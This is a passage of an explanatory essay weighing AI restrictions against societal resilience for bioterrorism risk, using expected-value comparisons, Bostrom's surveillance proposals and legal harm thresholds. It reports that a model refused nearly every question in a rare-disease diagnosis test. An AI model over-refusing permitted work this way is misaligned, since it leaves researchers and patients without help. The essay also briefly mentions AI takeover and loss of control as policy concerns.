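AI that makes both sides better at searching for flaws could therefore increase the danger for a time and then reduce it. This depends on the defender repairing flaws quickly, and a company can send a software update to millions of computers overnight. The nearest equivalent in biology is a vaccine, which somebody has to develop, test, manufacture and give to people one at a time. Biology could still follow the same pattern, but the dangerous period might last much longer. Air-cleaning equipment could shorten that period because it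 would work against many different agents.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on AI models will become less effective as more people can build or obtain the models, and that these controls also restrict beneficial uses. They therefore want more effort to go into societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They divide adaptation into three kinds: avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes that use less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For biological misuse, DNA screening is avoidance, clean air in public buildings is defence, and vaccination during an epidemic is remedy.

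This doesn't contradict Amodei, who also wants all three. They differ in how long they expect controls on models to remain useful. Bernardi and colleagues offer their framework as a way to generate ideas and make no claim about how well particular measures would work. Their worked examples concern elections, cyberattacks and loss of control to AI, where society may have time to learn from smaller failures. They also draw a comparison with road safety, where campaigns and speed limits helped reduce pedestrian deaths over many years.

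A first attack that kills a million people would allow no such learning, so adaptation has to come beforehand, when the expense is hardest to justify. Gronvall's proposal partly avoids this difficulty because she wants more funding for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would save lives in a natural pandemic even if no attack ever came.

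## What would the argument justify if its premises held?

If all five premises held, governments and AI companies would have a strong reason to act, but the argument doesn't establish what they should do. One option is to restrict access to AI models, which makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes and if no measure with fewer downsides would work as well.

### The expected-value case

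The usual way to weigh such a decision is to compare expected losses. Righetti estimates the expected losses from lone wolves who try to cause an epidemic. He imagines a future AI that enables a further 10 per cent of STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about 100 billion dollars, or roughly 8 million dollars a death.

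The estimate assumes an ability that the 2025 laboratory trial did not find, and it is very uncertain. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work, and their median answers imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, half his figure. His 90 per cent interval for total expected deaths in this scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. He concludes that such an AI would probably call for "some targeted mitigations", which is much weaker than a case for restricting AI in general.

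A restriction would save the full 100 billion dollars only if it removed all the added risk, but some attackers would switch to an open-weight model or a less careful company. The value of a restriction is therefore 100 billion dollars multiplied by the share of the risk it removes, minus what people lose because of it.

The following comparison uses invented inputs, apart from Righetti's estimate. Suppose that AI help with biology is worth 300 billion dollars a year to the world, and that a government can require one of two filters:

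- A narrow filter blocks 0.5 per cent of the useful help, which costs 1.5 billion dollars, and removes 30 per cent of the added risk.
- A broad filter blocks 10 per cent of the useful help, which costs 30 billion dollars, and removes 40 per cent of the added risk.

| Added risk per year | Net benefit of narrow filter | Net benefit of broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1.5 billion | −$26 billion |
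| $50 billion (close to the reviewers' medians) | $13.5 billion | −$10 billion |
| $100 billion (Righetti) | $28.5 billion | $10 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $298.5 billion | $370 billion |

At Righetti's figure, either filter is better than none, so the broad filter passes a cost-benefit test. But it is worse than the narrow one, because it costs $28.5 billion more and prevents only $10 billion more in expected losses. It is the better choice only if the added risk exceeds $285 billion a year. An estimate of the total risk can therefore justify some restriction without justifying a strict one.

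The lost benefits may be the hardest input to estimate. They can be large, as when Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every question in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. At Righetti's value per death, the broad filter's 30 billion dollars is equivalent to about 3,600 deaths a year, and part of that loss could be actual deaths from slower research or missed diagnoses. A government might easily ignore those deaths because nobody could identify the victims.

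### Who pays

Comparing totals also leaves out who is harmed and who pays. When a model refuses a harmless question, the researcher or patient who asked it doesn't get an answer. The developer pays to run the filter. But an epidemic would kill people all over the world, including many who had never used AI. A company that removes its filter saves the whole cost of running it but bears only a tiny part of the added risk, so its own interests may lead it to protect the public too little.

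Economists often recommend a tax on activities that harm third parties. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers an "AI danger tax" on this principle and compares it to a carbon tax. He notes two complications: AI models may also benefit people who don't pay for them, and it is harder to tax a possible future harm than a present one.

Making companies pay after an attack would work less well. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, or about $21 trillion in damages at the value he assigns to each death. No company could pay that, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter carelessness much less than the size of the harm suggests.

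### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value reasoning has a well-known weakness. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Bostrom later developed, an unarmed stranger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises him an enormous reward. Suppose Pascal puts the chance that the stranger will keep his word at one in a trillion, and the stranger then promises ten trillion times what the wallet holds. The expected return is ten times what Pascal would give up, and if he lowers the probability, the stranger can raise the reward. By this calculation, Pascal should hand over the wallet, which seems absurd.

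Claims about human extinction can have the same structure. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, and that banning some piece of biology software would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. The ban would then save 10,000 expected lives. But no evidence could distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, or from zero, so the result depends almost entirely on the number of future lives. An opponent could reply that the ban might delay a vaccine and so increase the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Hanson similarly says in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that it may be very hard to weigh extreme, unlikely scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less.

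The objection is much weaker against a risk of about 1 per cent a year. That adds up to roughly 10 per cent over ten years and 40 per cent over 50, and people routinely insure themselves against less likely events. The possible losses also have limits. Righetti's range for one epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and natural epidemics have killed that many people. If his probability is ten times too high, the expected loss falls to a tenth, and he can't make up the difference by assuming a larger disaster. Even then, the narrow filter in the earlier comparison would still be worth having.

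We can check whether a proposal depends on Pascal's mugging by leaving extinction out of the calculation and seeing whether the proposal is still worthwhile. The narrow filter passes this test. A policy that is worthwhile only because it might save all future generations needs much better evidence about the probability.

A probability can also be poorly supported without being tiny. Toby Ord's one-in-30 estimate for engineered pandemics is far too high for Pascal's mugging to apply, so David Thorstad's complaint about the evidence for that estimate is a separate objection. Someone could make the same complaint about Righetti's 1 per cent estimate, since its 90 per cent interval runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent.

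### The case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that this lack of evidence makes expected-value calculations unusable for AI policy. They say a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. They see neither for AI risk, so forecasters rely on personal judgement and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, and a restriction meant to reduce a risk could increase it.

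They also object on political principle. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It is not obvious how a cost-benefit analysis would count a violation of this principle. A compromise between the two camps wouldn't work either, in their view, because some measures that would help contain a superintelligent AI would make ordinary misuse harder to deal with.

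They therefore want policymakers to choose measures that people with very different values can accept, and that would still be useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty, for example by funding research into how malicious people use AI, about which very little is known.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the strategy that best meets these conditions is resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. It includes early-warning systems, defences against known dangers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They call these "no regret" policies because such measures would help whatever happens with AI. More cautiously, they favour open-weight releases and competition between developers. They accept that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and say governments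 should be ready to change course.

They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models. They make three main objections:

- Enforcement would fail. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, the cost keeps falling, and criminals would ignore the licensing rules.
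- Society would depend on a single barrier. If someone stole or leaked a model, or if its safety training failed, there might be little else to stop an attack.
- Power would be concentrated in a few companies. A flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it, and fewer outside researchers could study the most capable systems.

Filtering by the model itself is also difficult because harmfulness depends on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't reliably distinguish marketing from phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safety training can hinder casual attackers, but they would put the main defences at the points where attackers have to act, such as email filters against fraud and screening of orders for biological materials. They consider the risk of bioweapons real, but they call bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk because information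 about these weapons is already online.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that a policy needs an especially strong justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, puts the burden on people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the case for it must be. The essay describes how the American government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it, then later gave up most of those controls. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

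### How strong is the case against restrictions?

The later essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's slow effect on jobs but not about its dangers. By their account, he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify the government stopping companies from selling some products. They reply that he doesn't say which restrictions he wants or where they would end. This is a fair criticism of an open-ended power to block products, but it has less force against a specific rule, such as a required filter for a few biological topics.

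Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the premise that AI is normal but suggests that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct. It argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep resembling past technologies. But if AI is exceptionally powerful, a country has even more reason not to slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks, so the case for resilience doesn't depend on AI being normal.

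Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical examples come from computer security. For years, defenders have repaired their systems using freely available programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that computer worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a brief period, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Society could recover from that, but a similar period in biology could kill millions of people.

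The objection to probability estimates is also stronger for some risks than for others. A takeover by superintelligent AI has no comparable precedent. For bioterrorism, there is a short record of attempts, along with evidence about laboratory work and epidemics. This evidence is weak support for Righetti's estimate of 1 per cent, but it is enough to reject some estimates, such as an attack every month. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on resilience, and any amount implies some view about how serious the danger is.

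Some argue that restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones. Even so, if the added risk Righetti estimates were real, postponing it for six months would prevent 50 billion dollars of expected losses. A restriction would be justified only if it cost less than that and the delay applied everywhere.

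The two sides disagree less about practical measures than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor consider testing models before release relatively mild, and say it could give defenders time to prepare. They also support better screening of DNA orders, although compulsory screening would restrict companies and customers who have done nothing wrong. They would probably reply that legislators could pass a screening requirement in the normal way and that it would help against attackers who don't use AI.

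Resilience also changes the value of restricting AI. If DNA screening halved the added risk that Righetti estimates, only 50 billion dollars a year would remain. With the inputs used earlier, the narrow filter would still be worthwhile, but the broad one would do more harm than good. Strict controls on AI therefore look more reasonable when a government neglects screening, vaccines and clean air. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this neglect is common, because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, while a president can act alone to restrict a few companies.

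### Bostrom's remedies

The general solution Bostrom identifies for a type-1 vulnerability is far more drastic. It combines extremely effective preventive policing with global governance strong enough to make every state carry it out. If one person anywhere could kill billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom would also slow some dangerous research and speed up protective technologies, but he thinks ending technological development is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe. Censorship and controls on materials would help with only some threats.

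To show what this might involve, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI programs check the recordings and alert officials to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total. He expects that in his "easy nukes" world, after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

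Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system now. He acknowledges that it could protect a dictatorship from rebellion and make people afraid to live unconventionally, and that a bad world government might be impossible to remove. He argues that protection against civilisational vulnerabilities is one reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of his vulnerable world hypothesis. He leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against.

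He thinks reducing the number of people who want destruction is less promising, and suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might lower the type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that a new weapon could let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, with each power of ten in that range about equally likely. The range covers nearly four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers offsets only 0.3 of one, so it would prevent devastation in about 8 per cent of cases.

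That calculation assumes that everyone who wants to attack can do so. In Righetti's scenario, successful attacks would remain rare. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, halving the number of would-be attackers roughly halves it. Work on motives could therefore be much more useful against the danger he describes than against Bostrom's extreme cases.

Hanson objects that Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger governance because Bostrom considers them already well known. Hanson argues that a study that looks for new benefits of governance should also look for new harms. He cites the legal saying "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed for extreme situations tend to work badly in ordinary ones. He adds that governments already responded poorly to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology.

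Another objection is that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. If growing surveillance gradually made societies more totalitarian, it could enlarge the residual, and governments might respond with still more surveillance.

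If repressive surveillance creates more attackers, its overall effect on the risk depends on what share of them it stops. If it stops 90 per cent, their number would have to grow more than tenfold before the public was worse off. If it stops only 30 per cent, growth of 43 per cent would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore strongest against a partial system, which any government would have to build before a complete one. Ćirković relies mainly on a novel for support and gives no figures for how often repression produces people who want to destroy civilisation.

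He presents his alternatives as additions to Bostrom's proposals. One is to help people leave extremist movements and to limit the spread of totalitarian ideas. The other is to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that researchers can avoid the most dangerous ones. An attacker could also use such a map, so the people who make it would have to decide how much of it to publish.

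### From argument to threshold

Companies and legislators have turned the argument into more limited rules. These name a level of harm and attach duties to models that could contribute to it:

| Text | Harm it names | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards before release |
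| Anthropic's policy, known weapons | "Catastrophic damages", with no number | Classifiers, access controls and security |
| Anthropic's policy, novel weapons | Consequences at least comparable to COVID-19 | The same protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Published safety plans and incident reports |
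| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Safety plans, and a ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |

Righetti puts the line for what OpenAI calls "severe harm" at 100 billion dollars and says his scenario would meet it. But his estimate for the scenario is an average annual loss, while OpenAI's definition describes how bad the harm would be if it happened. An epidemic costing 21 trillion dollars would be severe harm even if it had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, which would make the expected loss only 21 million dollars. The level of harm alone therefore can't determine how much a safeguard is worth.

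Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence, and notes that this differs from the definitions in laws such as SB 53. Its threshold for known weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) says in a list of its policy changes that it revised the novel-weapons threshold in May to match the danger more closely.

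Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of AI development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some of the former commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

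Under the new policy, the company must also publish a risk report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is a cost-benefit judgement like the one above, but the company that profits from the models makes it, and the policy requires outside review only in some cases.

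California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers several kinds of incident, including those in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, so the law takes marginal risk into account. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and follow them, but the law doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model. New York's legislature wanted the RAISE Act to ban such releases, but amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

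California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far below nuclear scale. Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack would easily have reached it if an AI model had given the cult expert help. A low threshold is reasonable here because publishing a safety plan is a much smaller burden than withdrawing a model. But the law sets no minimum probability for the harm. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", which would exclude the mugger's promise to Pascal but leaves it unclear whether a chance of one in 10,000 a year would count.
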